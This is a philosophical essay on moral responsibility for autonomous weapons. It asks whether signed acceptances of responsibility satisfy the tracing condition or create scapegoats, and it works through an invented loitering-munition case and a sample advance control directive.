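# Signing for an autonomous weapon: whether formal acceptance of responsibility meets the tracing condition or creates scapegoats

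## What the tracing condition requires and what formal acceptance adds

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has launched it. Before such a weapon reaches the field, engineers certify test results, a designated official decides that the remaining hazards are tolerable (which defence officials call risk acceptance), and commanders authorise its use. Each of these is an instance of formal acceptance, a recorded act by which a person takes on responsibility for a weapon or its use. An armed force can produce these records when critics ask who will answer for a machine's mistakes, but whether they are a good answer depends on what makes a person morally responsible for something a machine did. One widely used standard for this is the tracing condition, which the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed in *Meaningful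 Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were addressing the responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no person fairly qualifies for it. Andreas Matthias named the problem in 2004 in writing about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow used it to argue against autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon kills civilians, the programmers may not have picked the target, and the commander who launched it may have been unable to predict that attack. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Possibly nobody was careless or meant harm. A government could decree that the commander is responsible, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blame without these may be unfair and hard for courts to enforce. The two philosophers do not think that every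 autonomous attack creates a gap. A commander who launches a weapon for the advantage it brings, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war, is plainly culpable.

By then, campaigners and diplomats had taken up a principle meant to prevent such gaps. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The principle is that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars agreed with this but disagreed about what would make control meaningful. Having a human present is not enough, because a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on causes the shot but has neither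 the information nor the options that control seems to need. The 2018 account tries to define meaningful human control through two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons of people and to the relevant facts around it. If the presence of children is a reason not to attack, the weapon must be able to detect children and behave differently when they are there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system can therefore score well in testing while responding to the wrong feature. Tracking also does not guarantee good conduct, since the people whose reasons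 a weapon follows may have bad ones.

### The condition in full

A system meets the tracing condition only if its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys it and who meets two requirements. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that their role and the system's effects may expose them to "legitimate moral reactions" from others, including blame.

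The same person must both understand the machine and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show why with a case in which programmers know their machine's limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but poor training leads them to overestimate the machine. Together the two groups have everything the condition requires, yet there is arguably a responsibility gap, because nobody who sees the danger feels responsible for preventing it. The example also explains why the two philosophers want tracing to do more than help find someone to blame afterwards. They want someone in the chain to be able and motivated to prevent the harm.

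The phrase "in a position to understand" makes the condition easier to meet than it first looks. An officer who never opened the test report on their desk does not understand the weapon, but was surely in a position to. It is less clear whether an officer was in that position if they had the report for only an hour, or if only an engineer could follow it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no threshold, and much of the dispute over signatures is about where to set one.

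### An invented case

In an invented case, an army buys a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until its sensors match a target and then dives on it. The army's test team flies it in 400 trials, all in clear weather, and in 2 of them it engages the wrong object. An engineer on the team knows that nobody tested it in dust. A colonel, whose post carries the authority to do so, accepts the risk. A lieutenant signs the acceptance form for the unit that will use it. Months later, in dust, the munition hits a civilian truck.

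Two wrong engagements in 400 is an error rate of 0.5 per cent. If the trials were independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval puts the true rate in clear weather below about 1.8 per cent. The trials give no upper limit for dust. A colonel who reads "0.5 per cent" has a sound estimate for clear weather, but the munition hit the truck in dust.

If the summary on the colonel's desk gave the error rate but left out the weather, nobody meets the tracing condition, as in the case of the programmers and commanders. The engineer knows about the dust but thinks that fielding the munition is the colonel's business, while the colonel knows that the decision is his to answer for but doesn't know about the dust. If the summary did mention the weather and the colonel read it, he meets the condition and the gap closes, because he understood the weapon's limits, knew that the decision was his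 to answer for, and knowingly ran the risk.

The lieutenant's signature doesn't change either verdict. If signing had led the lieutenant to find out about the dust, the result might change, but the discovery, not the signature, would have changed it.

### The drunk driver and the idea of ownership

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built the tracing condition from two ideas in the philosophy of responsibility, one of which gives it its name. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable, at that moment, of driving better. We still hold the driver responsible, because responsibility for the crash traces back to the earlier choice to drink, made knowing that a drive lay ahead and might end badly. If somebody had drugged the driver's tea or tampered with the brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

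Tracing is appealing for a weapon that nobody steers in its last seconds because it looks for responsibility in an earlier choice. Signing for the weapon is an obvious candidate for that choice, but a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of what the driver knew when drinking. If a driver signed a pledge to answer for any crash and then unknowingly drank drugged tea, the pledge would not put that driver in the drunk driver's position. It might make the driver liable in the way an insurer is liable, but that liability would not come from tracing.

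The driver's story involves one person, but a weapon involves a machine and many people, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea with the example of an airline pilot. Modern aircraft carry collision avoidance systems to which pilots defer by default in a split-second emergency. Pilots ought to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow the right action when the moment comes. Those who skip the check and later find themselves unable to take it may be responsible for the collision. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and when one of them has failed, responsibility passes back to that person. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that users can examine. In the invented case, the lieutenant cannot properly examine the munition because its paperwork conceals the weather of its trials.

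The second idea is ownership, from the 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* by the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which has two ingredients. The process that produces the action must respond to reasons well enough, and it must be the agent's own. A person under hypnosis or secret brain stimulation might respond to reasons perfectly well and still lack responsibility, because the process belongs to someone else. People make a process their own by "taking responsibility" for it, for which Fischer and Ravizza set three conditions:

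- The agent sees that their decisions have effects in the world.
- The agent sees that others may have moral reactions toward them because of those effects.
- Both views rest in an appropriate way on the agent's evidence.

In this theory, taking responsibility means acquiring certain beliefs, not performing a single act such as signing a form. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, says that people typically acquire these beliefs gradually through moral education, and that they include the belief that one is a "fair target" for moral reactions. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, also treats ownership as a matter of having certain beliefs. A person takes responsibility for a way of deciding, such as ordinary practical reasoning, which is broader than any particular act a form could name.

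Extending this account to weapons is a large step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which a commander acts, so the commander can own it or fail to own it. Everyone who grows up among other people comes to own their practical reasoning, but ownership of a weapon needs another source, which they take to be training and experience. A defender of sign-offs could reply that a deliberate, solemn act is a reasonable substitute for upbringing. The theory doesn't rule that out, provided that the act produces the required beliefs and that those beliefs rest on evidence.

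Fischer calls the account "subjective", which has an awkward result. Alfred Mele, a critic, imagined a man named Phil who becomes convinced by philosophical argument that nobody is ever truly responsible. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Phil is not an apt target for blame once he stops thinking he is one, and they admit that this is among the most contentious parts of their view. Applied to armies, it would excuse an officer who sincerely never thought of the weapon as his to answer for. The 2018 wording is less generous, since the officer need only have been in a position to think of it that way. Someone who has signed a form headed "acceptance of responsibility" will find it hard to claim that the thought never occurred to them. The signature is fairly good evidence that the signer could see themselves as accountable, but as evidence that they knew about the dust it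 is only as good as the information that came with it.

### Endorsement, acceptance and the signature

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that to own the mechanism that leads to an action, an agent must "properly understand and endorse" it. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour can be traced to such understanding and endorsement. Their condition does not require a recorded act of acceptance, and they argue against relying on official procedure alone. Liu and Xu later restate the condition as requiring that behaviour be traced to human "comprehension and acceptance". They probably mean the same thing, but "acceptance" can refer to agreeing with an idea, taking on a job or taking delivery of goods, and an armed force that uses acceptance forms may easily read it in the last sense.

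Fischer and Ravizza understood acceptance as an attitude. The colonel accepts responsibility for the munition if he sees its behaviour as flowing from his decision and sees himself as someone others may rightly blame for it. He could hold this attitude without signing anything or anyone else knowing, and he could sign without thinking about what he was accepting.

Acceptance can also mean taking up a role. Fischer (2010), in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, distinguishes moral responsibility from role-responsibility, the duties that go with a post. The two usually coincide because people usually take up their posts voluntarily, but they can diverge when a role is "thrust upon one". In his example, a dean forces a professor at gunpoint to chair the department, and she is presumably not to blame for neglecting the chair's duties. Mere coaxing would not excuse her. A military order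 is somewhere between coaxing and force at gunpoint, which makes the lieutenant's case harder than the professor's. The role reading has some support in the 2018 text. Part (b) mentions the role a person occupies, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a person's place in a recognised structure of duties helps determine whether we can legitimately see that person as in control.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) come nearest in this literature to an argument for the signature. In *Meaningful human control*, they try to turn tracking and tracing into properties that engineers can build for. They want organisations to log every relevant human decision about design, use and policy, so that an investigator can connect what the machine did to the people who decided. Without such a log, they argue, tracing fails even if everyone acted responsibly and with full awareness.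 They concede that this may be "a more demanding form of tracing" than the original. The link must also run in both directions, so that an investigator can trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it, and the people who made those decisions were aware at the time of the responsibility that came with them. A signature gives the investigator a trail but does not give the signer that awareness, and the record would look the same whether or not the signer had it.

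Formal acceptance adds a name that others can find and some evidence of what the signer realised. The 2018 condition does not require formal acceptance, so a weapon could meet the condition with no paperwork, although outsiders might not be able to tell.

### When blame becomes scapegoating

An organisation that wants somebody to take the blame also needs a findable name. Scapegoating here means blaming a person out of proportion to their knowledge and control, in a way that shields others. Three tests follow from this definition: what the person knew or could reasonably have found out, what they could have done about it, and who escapes scrutiny because attention has settled on that person.

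Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer a standard for knowledge and control, and warn against treating people as a "legal scapegoat" for a system that has left its proper bounds. They adopt a rule from research on human-machine cooperation that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over the system, and that their authority should not exceed their actual ability to control it. Giving someone formal power without that ability breaks the rule. One of their examples is a manager who has the final say over hiring but will "merely sign off" on an algorithm's recommendations without engaging in the assessment.

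An inquiry that blames someone too heavily by mistake treats them unjustly, but it makes them a scapegoat only if the blame shields someone else. Nobody has to plan this. If investigators begin with the last signature on the file and stop there, they shield the people further up, even if unintentionally. Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a similar concept, describing a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it.

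The lieutenant may deserve some blame. If the dust was visible and launching was the lieutenant's own choice, that choice is open to criticism. An inquiry could censure the lieutenant for it without scapegoating anyone, provided it also asked the colonel about the risk decision and the engineer about the silence. The inquiry would be scapegoating the lieutenant if it relied on the acceptance form instead of asking those questions. Even a person who is responsible in Fischer and Ravizza's sense may deserve little blame. They insist that a person can be responsible for an act without being blameworthy for it, and Fischer allows that someone can be an appropriate candidate for blame even when blaming them would be unfair.

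Part (b) of the tracing condition requires the person to understand that others may have *legitimate* moral reactions toward them. A lieutenant who signs because the army will want a name if something goes wrong understands, perhaps better than anyone else in the chain of command, that blame is likely. Believing that blame is likely is different from believing that it would be deserved, and a signature doesn't show which of the two the signer believes.

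## The case for accepting responsibility in advance

The lieutenant's signature leaves open whether the lieutenant would deserve any later blame. Some philosophers think accepting responsibility beforehand can help settle that question. People take on liabilities by agreement all the time. A guarantor who signs for a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, although the guarantor neither borrowed nor spent the money. But the guarantor only owes money, and nobody thinks the guarantor did wrong. Anyone who wants a signature to settle responsibility for a killing has to show that an agreement can also make a person a fair target of blame and punishment.

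### Blame by agreement

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose "blank check" responsibility as an answer to Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons.

Sparrow imagines a weapon that forms and revises its own beliefs, learns from experience and acts on reasons its makers and users cannot always predict, rather than only choosing the means to an end it was given. Suppose it kills a platoon of enemy soldiers who are plainly surrendering. Sparrow thinks blaming the weapon would be irrational, because punishment must be able to make its object suffer and the weapon feels nothing. He also thinks it would be unfair to blame anyone else. Since just war theory requires that somebody be responsible for what happens in war, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

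Champagne and Tonkens accept most of this, including that it is unfair simply to assign the blame to a commander. They also reject some easier solutions. Engineers could build limits into the machine so that it never disobeys, but then it would no longer be the machine Sparrow described. Engineers could also reprogram it after the massacre, which might prevent the next one but would leave nobody responsible for the first. Champagne and Tonkens say the dilemma does not apply to the military robots that existed when they wrote, because the people who programmed or activated those robots can be held responsible.

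Champagne and Tonkens reject Sparrow's assumption that a person can be responsible for an act only if they have some causal connection to it beyond a prior agreement. They argue that people can create responsibility by agreeing that it exists, just as the word "chair" refers to chairs only because speakers treat it that way. A person of high military or political standing, such as a president or a general, would agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the robots do. Everyone would then know who was responsible, even though that person could not know in advance how much blame they would have to take.

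Champagne and Tonkens make accepting responsibility a condition of holding the post. In return, the signer gets the office and its prestige, but gives up some freedom without knowing what the future will bring. Punishment could mean loss of rank, fines or prison. Champagne and Tonkens would also credit the signer with anything admirable the robots do, since a fair exchange should include credit as well as blame.

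Champagne and Tonkens require a high-ranking signer because the signer must get something in exchange for the risk of being held responsible. A president gets a great deal and can also decide not to send the robots to war at all. A lieutenant who signs an acceptance form gets almost nothing and may have no say over whether the army fields the weapon. Their argument therefore does not support having an army's most junior officer sign the form.

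Champagne and Tonkens concede that blaming someone without a causal link is akin to scapegoating. In their scheme, informed and unforced consent makes the blame fair, the same standard that researchers use when they recruit patients for experiments. The signer must know that the robots make their own decisions and that nobody can hold the robots responsible, and must be free to decline. If somebody forces the signer to agree, the signer is not liable and the person who applied the force arguably is. Soldiers further down the chain of command could also put on record whether they are willing to use the weapon and so share responsibility for it. Champagne and Tonkens call this "vouching for" the machine, as opposed to blaming somebody afterwards. Whether consent is enough to make the blame fair is disputed, and the requirement that consent be free fits awkwardly with a rule that makes acceptance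 compulsory for anyone who wants the job.

They cite a ship's captain as a familiar example. Part of the captain's job is to accept blame for what the ship's officers do, even when no clear causal chain leads back to the captain. The comparison helps them less than they suggest, because a captain ordinarily trains the officers, disciplines them and can relieve them of duty, and we blame captains partly for how they used those powers. The signer for Sparrow's weapon would have far less influence over it, so more of the justification would have to come from the agreement alone.

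Champagne and Tonkens also make a practical argument that does not depend on theories of blame. A leader who will go to prison for a massacre has a strong reason to demand proof that the weapon behaves as it should, and to refuse it if the proof is poor. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign. If none would, that might be enough to halt the development of such weapons, which Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse in any case. A cynic could reply that after each disaster the army will punish one signer and find another. They answer that people learn from disasters and would become slower to sign, though they offer no evidence for this, only a general confidence that people are reasonable.

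In the invented case, a general who had signed a blank check for the munition would be responsible even if the colonel's summary had left out the weather. The driver's family would know at once who had to answer, without waiting for an inquiry to establish who knew about the dust. But the general may have done nothing wrong apart from agreeing to be responsible.

### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who work on the ethics of defence technology, think the blank check picks out the signer for the wrong reason. In their view, responsibility that comes with an office is only nominal and risks creating scapegoats. They want what they call meaningful moral responsibility, which must be justified and fair, and which the person must accept as a judgement on their own character, not merely in their role as an institution's representative.

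On the usual view, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they intended it, caused it and understood what their action might lead to. (Taddeo and Blanchard also list free choice, but set it aside as a general problem about free will.) Autonomous weapons are unpredictable, which puts all three conditions in doubt. Many people may do harmless pieces of work that combine into a result none of them intended. A deliberate action may have an effect that the person did not intend. And a commander cannot weigh the morality of effects that nobody could have foreseen.

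Some of the unpredictability is technical. Image classifiers can make confident mistakes after changes to a few pixels that no human eye would notice, and there are far too many possible changes to test them all. Some comes from the system's surroundings. Taddeo and Blanchard borrow the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators may have every reason to trust it and still be unable to say what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. They separate such surprises from malfunctions. If a part fails because the maker skipped an inspection, the maker was negligent. The surprises that concern Taddeo and Blanchard come from a system that works as designed in circumstances nobody anticipated, so there may be no negligence to find.

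They propose that people accept responsibility in advance. Someone who designs, develops or deploys the weapon knows that it may do something unpredicted, takes every available measure to limit the harm, hopes that nothing goes wrong, and accepts the blame if it does. They call this a moral gambit. A commander who takes it accepts responsibility for everything that might follow from using the weapon in a specific operation, foreseen or not. Nobody can order a person to take the gambit, and it can't come automatically with a post. Soldiers take it only if they have a real choice about whether to use the weapon.

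The gambit is close to the blank check but stricter in two respects. Champagne and Tonkens would let a country write acceptance into the terms of high office, while Taddeo and Blanchard would regard an acceptance obtained that way as worthless. Besides agreeing, the person must also have intentionally taken part in building or using the weapon, their decision must have helped cause the outcome, and they must be fully aware of the uncertainty. Acceptance then extends their responsibility from the effects they could foresee to the ones they could not.

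A person can't be fully aware of the risks without help, so Taddeo and Blanchard set out eight duties for defence institutions. Institutions should buy systems whose workings people can interpret directly, because an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model may misdescribe it. They should assess which features make the weapon's choice of targets hard to predict, and work to reduce them. Decision-makers need a thorough understanding of the technology and of the place where they will use the weapon, and institutions must give them prompt, accurate information about the weapon's specification, development and purchase. Every decision for or against use should rest on a risk-benefit analysis and on military necessity. Institutions must minimise the chance of deaths, for example with a remote off-switch. After a mistake they owe the victims redress, which does not cancel individuals' blame.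 They should also have the weapon and its acquisition process audited against ethical standards.

Even with all eight in place, Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, meaning those whose purpose is not to kill or permanently injure people. A weapon designed to destroy equipment can qualify. With a lethal weapon, the person who accepts the blame is gambling with other people's lives, and Taddeo and Blanchard hold that no degree of willingness makes this permissible. The laws of war protect civilians from attack, and using an unpredictable weapon is incompatible with that protection. Enemy soldiers are a harder case, because many theorists think that soldiers give up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard grant this for the sake of argument, but reply that soldiers give up the right on the understanding that the enemy will kill them intentionally and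 only when it is militarily necessary, which excludes deaths caused by a machine doing something nobody intended.

The line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is less firm than it looks, because it depends on a weapon's purpose and not its effect. Taddeo and Blanchard admit that a weapon sent to destroy an unattended radar may kill a passer-by, so the person who sends it also risks killing someone, though the risk is lower. They therefore require a high level of assurance that the risk of accidental death is as low as possible. A defender of lethal weapons could then ask why a lethal weapon with an equally low rate of mistakes should not be acceptable. Taddeo and Blanchard would presumably answer that nobody can establish such a rate for a weapon that selects human targets in open-ended conditions, but this is a claim about testing and could change.

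The invented munition probably fails their test. If the army bought it to attack crewed vehicles, it is a lethal weapon, and the colonel may not take the gambit however sincerely he accepts the blame. If it attacks only unattended equipment, he might be allowed to, but only after being told that it was never tested in dust.

### Responsibility through command

The blank check and the gambit both assume that ordinary responsibility no longer applies when a weapon chooses its own targets. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes this by defining what a commander controls. On his definition, you control an outcome if you can give an order such that the outcome would occur if you gave it and would not occur if you didn't. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so a lucky coincidence doesn't count as control.

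A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls whether the compound is bombed. If the order is to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, the commander does not control which targets the weapon attacks, because in a similar situation it might have attacked something else or nothing. But the commander does control whether there is any chance of an attack. Himmelreich calls the existence of that chance a probabilistic outcome, and argues that control over it is enough to make the commander responsible for taking the risk.

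Himmelreich imagines a killer who has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Commanders usually mean well, so Himmelreich adds a case in which a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander may have acted perfectly reasonably, but we can still expect the commander to explain why the risk was worth taking, and perhaps to apologize.

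The invented munition shows how much a commander can control in this sense. Suppose its true error rate in clear weather is the 0.5 per cent found in the trials, and errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong engagement in 100 launches is then 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. The colonel cannot influence which launch goes wrong or what it hits, but he decides whether the army runs that risk at all, and it is reasonable to ask him to justify that decision.

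Some philosophers reply that the commander still lacks the necessary knowledge. Himmelreich thinks this objection is weaker than it seems. Everybody knows that weapons make mistakes, armies test them before use, and we expect decision-makers to find out more when more is at stake. But knowing that something may go wrong is much less than knowing that the munition is untested in dust. Himmelreich's reply is enough to show that the colonel is answerable, meaning that he has to explain himself. Blame requires more, and Himmelreich says it depends on things such as the evidence available to the commander and whether the decision was negligent or reckless. He describes control as only a partial ground of responsibility, and he leaves open how improbable a result can be and still fall within the risk the commander took.

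If Himmelreich is right, a commander becomes answerable by giving the order and does not need to accept responsibility separately. A signature would be useful as proof that the commander gave the order and knew it carried a risk.

Kraska (2021), in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict*, reaches a similar conclusion from military law and institutions. His study, from the US Naval War College, finds no accountability gap, because commanders are always directly and individually accountable for every weapon and method their force uses. This includes choosing, overseeing and using autonomous weapons. They answer to military and civilian superiors, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions, including those under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces.

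Kraska's position has the great advantage that armies already work this way. A superior can call on a commander to explain what happened even if the commander didn't pick the target or sign anything special. But a rule that the commander always answers doesn't make it fair to blame the commander in every case, so the rule alone doesn't close the responsibility gap. It does give victims somebody who must explain and who may face sanctions. Whether armed forces impose those sanctions in practice has to be checked against their track record.

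Himmelreich's commander can decide only whether to take the risk, but Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that commanders can do much more before launch. He is concerned with "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or stop once they are under way. Following Sean Welsh, he distinguishes the firing loop, in which the weapon carries out its rules, from the policy loop, in which people set those rules. He thinks meaningful human control depends on people being in the policy loop.

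Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still in the field. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or load a list of markings that it must never strike. Each limit rules out some possible mistakes. Wood points out that weapons that already seem acceptable are used in a similar way. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters can't steer the fragments, and has to think beforehand about who else might be inside.

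Wood calls a system "will-extending" if people use it to carry out a decision they have made themselves, and "will-offloading" if it leads them to hand over the decision. His main example of a will-offloading system is software that recommends targets to a human who has the final say. Wood thinks that a person who habitually defers to these recommendations controls nothing, even though the arrangement looks safer because they approve every strike. In his view, a commander who set careful limits on an off-the-loop weapon has a great deal of control.

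Wood's argument depends on a competent user. Someone who launches a weapon has the relevant kind of control only if they know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and to narrow the possibilities. Wood also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and he assumes that armies act in good faith. His competence requirement is close to the first part of the tracing condition, but he rejects Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's other condition, that the weapon itself respond to moral reasons. He argues that a thermostat is under its owner's control even though it doesn't know why the owner wants a warm room.

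### Advance control directives

Wood's limits are useful as evidence of responsibility only if somebody records what they are, who chose them, and why. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes recording this information in an advance control directive. She models it on the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later become unable to decide.

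Devitt starts with the limits of supervising autonomous systems in real time. Some, such as software that responds to a cyberattack, act faster than anyone can follow. Others, such as a submarine drone crossing an ocean, do almost nothing for long periods, and their supervisors stop paying attention. A swarm may make more decisions at once than one person can watch. In each case the supervisor will understand little, so she wants commanders to do their thinking beforehand, without time pressure.

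The signature comes at the end of a long process that Devitt calls advance control planning. The commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts, decision scientists and people with operational experience. They run the weapon through simulated missions, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones until a human can follow each decision. From this they work out what the weapon may do, what it must not do, and the conditions that trigger each choice. They also consider the harm it might do by failing to act. Devitt asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded ship.

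The directive is meant to secure both moral and legal responsibility. Moral responsibility, on Devitt's account, has three requirements, and the planning is supposed to provide for each of them:

- Autonomy: the commander decides freely, without coercion or manipulation and without simply deferring to a machine.
- Knowledge: the commander has expert advice about the likely outcomes, and has discussed it at length. Courts and doctors give more weight to a patient's directive if it came out of sustained conversations with a medical team than if it followed a single talk.
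- Capability: the commander can reason about probabilities and hypothetical situations and knows how the system works and when it stops. Devitt wants armies to train and test people for this.

Legal responsibility requires an adequate link between the weapon and an identifiable person who directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour. The directive is supposed to document that link for periods when the weapon is out of contact.

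Devitt also says a directive can be invalid, just as a patient's choice of treatment is invalid if it was based on misleading or insufficient information. She argues that a commander who received only part of the facts, to suit somebody's agenda, was not acting autonomously enough to be morally responsible. This differs greatly from the blank check, whose signer vouches for whatever happens. If an official deliberately removed the weather from the colonel's summary, the colonel's signature on a directive would not make him morally responsible for the truck.

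She suggests that the commander who prepares and signs the directive needs to know the weapon intimately, while senior leaders need a good summary of its main decision points and limits. She also suggests that, perhaps as a general rule, the higher commander should accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it.

Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility in enough depth. She urges armies to take this seriously, since war is at least as confusing. But she argues that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind, and that engineers can restrict it to functions that people can plan for. This helps in foreseeable cases, but she concedes that perhaps no contract can fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and she leaves open whether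 such systems can be predictable enough. In her view, an autonomous weapon should have a directive if its use is justified in a particular case, but the directive doesn't justify the weapon.

A 2026 proposal would have commanders mark on a map where a weapon may use each level of autonomy, for a limited time and within its certified capabilities. In the invented case, testers might certify the munition for clear weather only. The colonel could then mark a ridge where it may attack unaided tonight, and a zone near a village where an operator must approve each attack. He would leave the farm road unmarked, so no attack could take place there. Both permissions would lapse at dawn, and he would have to decide again. A commander who signs an open-ended acceptance may be answering for conditions that changed long ago. With a map, each acceptance covers a place and a period that the commander could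 reasonably have known about. The map still depends on the certificate, and if the certificate failed to mention clear weather, the colonel could mark the ridge on a dusty night.

### A sample directive for the invented munition

Devitt lists nine kinds of content for a directive and leaves the details to each country. A hypothetical directive for the loitering munition, with the limits marked on a map, could read as follows.

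1. Capability: The munition carries one warhead and flies for up to 30 minutes. In 400 trials, all in clear weather, it engaged the wrong object twice. Nobody has tested it in dust, smoke, rain or fog.
2. Operating conditions: The unit may launch only if visibility is at least five kilometres and the forecast shows no dust for the next hour. An observer must confirm this no more than ten minutes before launch.
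3. Authorised missions: The munition may attack armoured vehicles in Area 4 on the attached map, from 22:00 to 04:00 tonight. Area 4 excludes the farm road and everything within one kilometre of it.
4. Law and policy: The legal adviser has checked Area 4 against the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and has attached a note of any doubts.
5. Aims and risk: The colonel wants to stop armour crossing the ridge and authorises up to 20 launches. At the error rate found in the trials, there is a chance of about 10 per cent that at least one will hit the wrong object. If the true rate is 1.8 per cent, the chance is about 30 per cent. The colonel accepts this risk, and also the unmeasured risk that dust will rise during a flight.
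6. Responsibility: The test engineer answers for the accuracy and completeness of item 1, and the manufacturer for the functions it designed. The colonel answers for the limits and for the risk in item 5. The lieutenant answers for the checks in item 2, and may refuse any launch without penalty.
7. Safety: Nobody can recall the munition after launch. If it finds no target, it flies to the marked ditching point and disarms itself.
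8. Damaged munitions: The unit reports the location of any munition that fails to explode and keeps people away until engineers destroy it.
9. Records: The munition transmits its sensor data before each attack. The unit files the data with the observer's weather report.

Suppose a munition hits a civilian truck while this directive is in force. If the observer reported dust and the lieutenant launched anyway, the lieutenant broke an easily checked rule, despite having the right to refuse. If the dust rose ten minutes into the flight, responsibility traces to the colonel. He knew the munition was untested in dust and nobody could recall it, and he accepted the risk in writing. He must explain why stopping the armour was worth it, and he deserves blame if it plainly wasn't. If the engineer wrote "400 trials, two errors" and left out the weather, the engineer must answer for the omission, and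 any blame for the colonel depends on whether he should have asked about it.

The munition might also hit a truck that had strayed into Area 4 on a clear night, even though everyone had followed the directive. Himmelreich would say that the colonel is answerable for the risk in item 5 but may not be blameworthy. If a general or president had accepted full responsibility in advance for the whole programme, Champagne and Tonkens would hold that person responsible instead of the colonel, and would allow them to be punished. Taddeo and Blanchard would object to item 3, because armoured vehicles have crews and they think nobody may take such a gamble with a lethal weapon.

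## The case that understanding and ownership count, not the signature

The sample directive can make the colonel responsible because of what he learned before signing it. An army might answer that its ordinary planning already teaches officers such things, so following the official procedure is enough. Mark Roorda made a similar argument in 2016 about NATO's targeting procedure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replied that responsibility depends on what a commander understands and regards as their own, which an official duty cannot guarantee.

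### Why following the procedure is not enough

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Roorda disagreed with critics such as Peter Asaro, who think that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argued that NATO's procedure already requires commanders to plan an operation and choose suitable weapons for it. Commanders who follow the procedure will use an autonomous weapon only where it can behave as they intend. A commander who uses one anywhere else does so knowingly, and responsibility traces to that culpable decision. Roorda concluded that neither case leaves a responsibility gap.

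Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone can control an event from far away and long beforehand, but they reject the assumption that present procedures will be enough for any future weapon. Roorda's two cases do not cover a commander who follows every step in good faith but misjudges the weapon and unknowingly uses it in the wrong place. The colonel did this if his summary omitted the weather.

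To show how easily this could happen, they turn to Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Saxon listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous drone:

1. How its range, accuracy and explosive power compare with those of human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be nearby.
2. Whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place.
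3. Whether the mission or the conditions call for closer human supervision.
4. Whether the general or the general's staff could deactivate it at once.
5. Whether its software is robust, and in particular whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over.
6. How well its operators know the technology, the operation and the laws of war.

The colonel can easily answer the fourth question, since nobody can recall the munition. The error rate helps him with the first. But he cannot say whether the munition will tell trucks from armoured vehicles there or whether it needs closer supervision, because both depend on the dust. The fifth question needs a software specialist. A procedure can require him to consider all six questions, and a form can record that he did, but neither gives him the answers. Saxon also warned that the advantage of reacting quickly may influence how much human judgement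 commanders think they need.

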